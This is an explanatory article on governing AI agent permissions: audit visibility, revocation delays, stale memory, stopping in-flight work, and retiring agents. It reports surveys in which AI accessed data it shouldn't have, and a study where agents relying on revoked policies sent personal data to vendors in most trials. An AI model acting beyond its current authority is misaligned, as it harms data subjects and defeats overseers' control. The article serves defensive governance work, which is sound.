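Many organisations can't yet reconstruct what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In 70% of their organisations, AI could decide and act on matters that had needed a person's sign-off a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit everything an agent did. A larger share, 84%, claimed to have visibility into AI's access to data and systems in general.

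Illumio published the survey, which covered 10 markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells security software that limits connections between systems, so it benefits from such findings, and the answers are self-reported. Among respondents, 24% said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have. The true share could be higher, because an organisation that can't audit every action may miss some incidents.

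### How long withdrawn access lasts

Suppose HR removes the clerk's access to a document at 9:00 on Monday. The index copies permissions from the document system every four hours, and the last copy finished just before 9:00. The clerk can therefore still retrieve the document until 13:00.

If she asks about it at 12:59, the software stores the answer for 24 hours. She can ask the same question and get that answer until 12:59 on Tuesday. The longest possible delay is the sum of the two periods:

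4 hours + 24 hours = 28 hours.

The firm could shorten the delay in several ways.

| Change | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| None | 28 hours |
| Copy permissions every 15 minutes | 24 hours 15 minutes |
| Store answers for only one hour | 5 hours |
| Make both of these changes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Delete affected answers when new permissions arrive | 4 hours |
| Check current permissions before using any passage or stored answer | Until the next request |

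Copying permissions 16 times as often saves less than four hours because the cache causes most of the delay. The firm should fix the cache first. Checking current permissions on every request is the most effective option, but the assistant then can't answer when the document system is unavailable. For emergencies, the firm could keep a short list of blocked documents that the enforcement point checks on every request.

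These calculations don't include conversation memory. If the assistant keeps a fact from the document in memory and never checks its source again, the delay has no limit. No setting can take back an answer the clerk has already read or saved.

Memory can also preserve rules that the firm has withdrawn. Some memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it in their history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five such systems with pairs of old and new policies. In one pair, the old policy let an agent send personal data to outside vendors, and the new one prohibited it.

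Two of the five systems returned the old policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. One of these, mem0, normally hides expired records, but the researchers had turned that protection off. Across the two systems, agents took the prohibited action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was outdated. When a filter removed invalid records before the model received them, no agent took the prohibited action.

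The filter works only if the system has marked the old record as invalid. When the researchers supplied the policies as ordinary text, three of the systems didn't do this in any of nine scenarios. The firm should therefore keep its current policies in one official source and enforce limits outside the model, so that the assistant can't authorise a payment using an old refund limit from its memory.

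### Stopping work that has already begun

Withdrawing an agent's permission is harder when the agent has already passed work to other systems. If the firm stops its nightly refund job after finding a fault, 40 approved refunds may already be in the payment system's queue, and these can still go through. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains the gaps left by the usual revocation steps.

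| Step | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The agent's software accepted or attempted the cancellation | Subtasks and messages it has already sent |
| End the program | That program has stopped | Queued work, scheduled jobs and tasks on other computers |
| Revoke the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, cached permissions and work already accepted |

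Short token lifetimes reduce the last problem but don't remove it, because a payment system may check the token when it accepts a refund request but not when it pays the refund.

Zhu and Wang propose giving each period of authority a number. To withdraw access, the organisation retires the current number, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each system that can act then blocks anything that depends on the old number. Finally, the organisation accounts for all work in transit between systems. If any system can't report its state, the result is "indeterminate", and the organisation must not treat the lack of response as proof that the work has stopped.

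In the researchers' tests, late actions still went through when the software only cancelled the task or only retired the number. The software blocked them when it also set up the barrier. The researchers tested their own small implementation without outside services, so the results support the method's logic but don't show how well commercial products would apply it.

An agent may also be working for several people, so if the clerk loses her access, the firm shouldn't stop the agent's work for an accountant. Zhu and Wang let such work continue only if it has separate, current authority. The delegation field in the firm's log must therefore identify whose permission each task depends on.

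### Access reviews and retiring agents

Permissions that were right at launch can become too broad as people change jobs and the assistant gains tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works surveyed dealt with authority.

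The firm therefore has to repeat the permission clean-up. It could review the assistant's access every three months, and also whenever it adds a tool or the assistant's owner leaves. The reviewer would use the log to compare the permissions each agent has with those it used. If the assistant hasn't opened a supplier folder for 90 days, the assistant's owner must justify the access or remove it. An unused permission may still be needed. For example, finance may need some files only at the end of the year, so the firm could grant that access each December and let it expire in January.

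A review needs a complete list of agents and an owner for each. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a register that records every agent's version, owner, status and risk level. Many organisations lack this information. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

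Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in use. He argues that the business leader who approved the agent should answer for its results, while the head of security should be responsible for its limits and how quickly the organisation can stop it. This division suits the firm, because the head of support knows whether clerks still need the refund tool, and security staff know how to restrict it.

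When the firm no longer needs an agent, deleting its program isn't enough. Drawing on the Coalition's guidance and Zhu and Wang's work, the firm could retire it in these steps:

1. Stop the agent from accepting new tasks.
2. Revoke its identity, its tokens and any permissions it has passed to other agents.
3. Have the mail and payment systems refuse its remaining requests, then cancel queued work or give it to a person.
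4. Erase its private keys, and remove its memory and cached answers unless the firm must keep them.
5. Mark the agent as retired in the register, and keep its logs for the required period.
6. Send a harmless request with the old credentials to each connected system, and confirm that every one refuses it.
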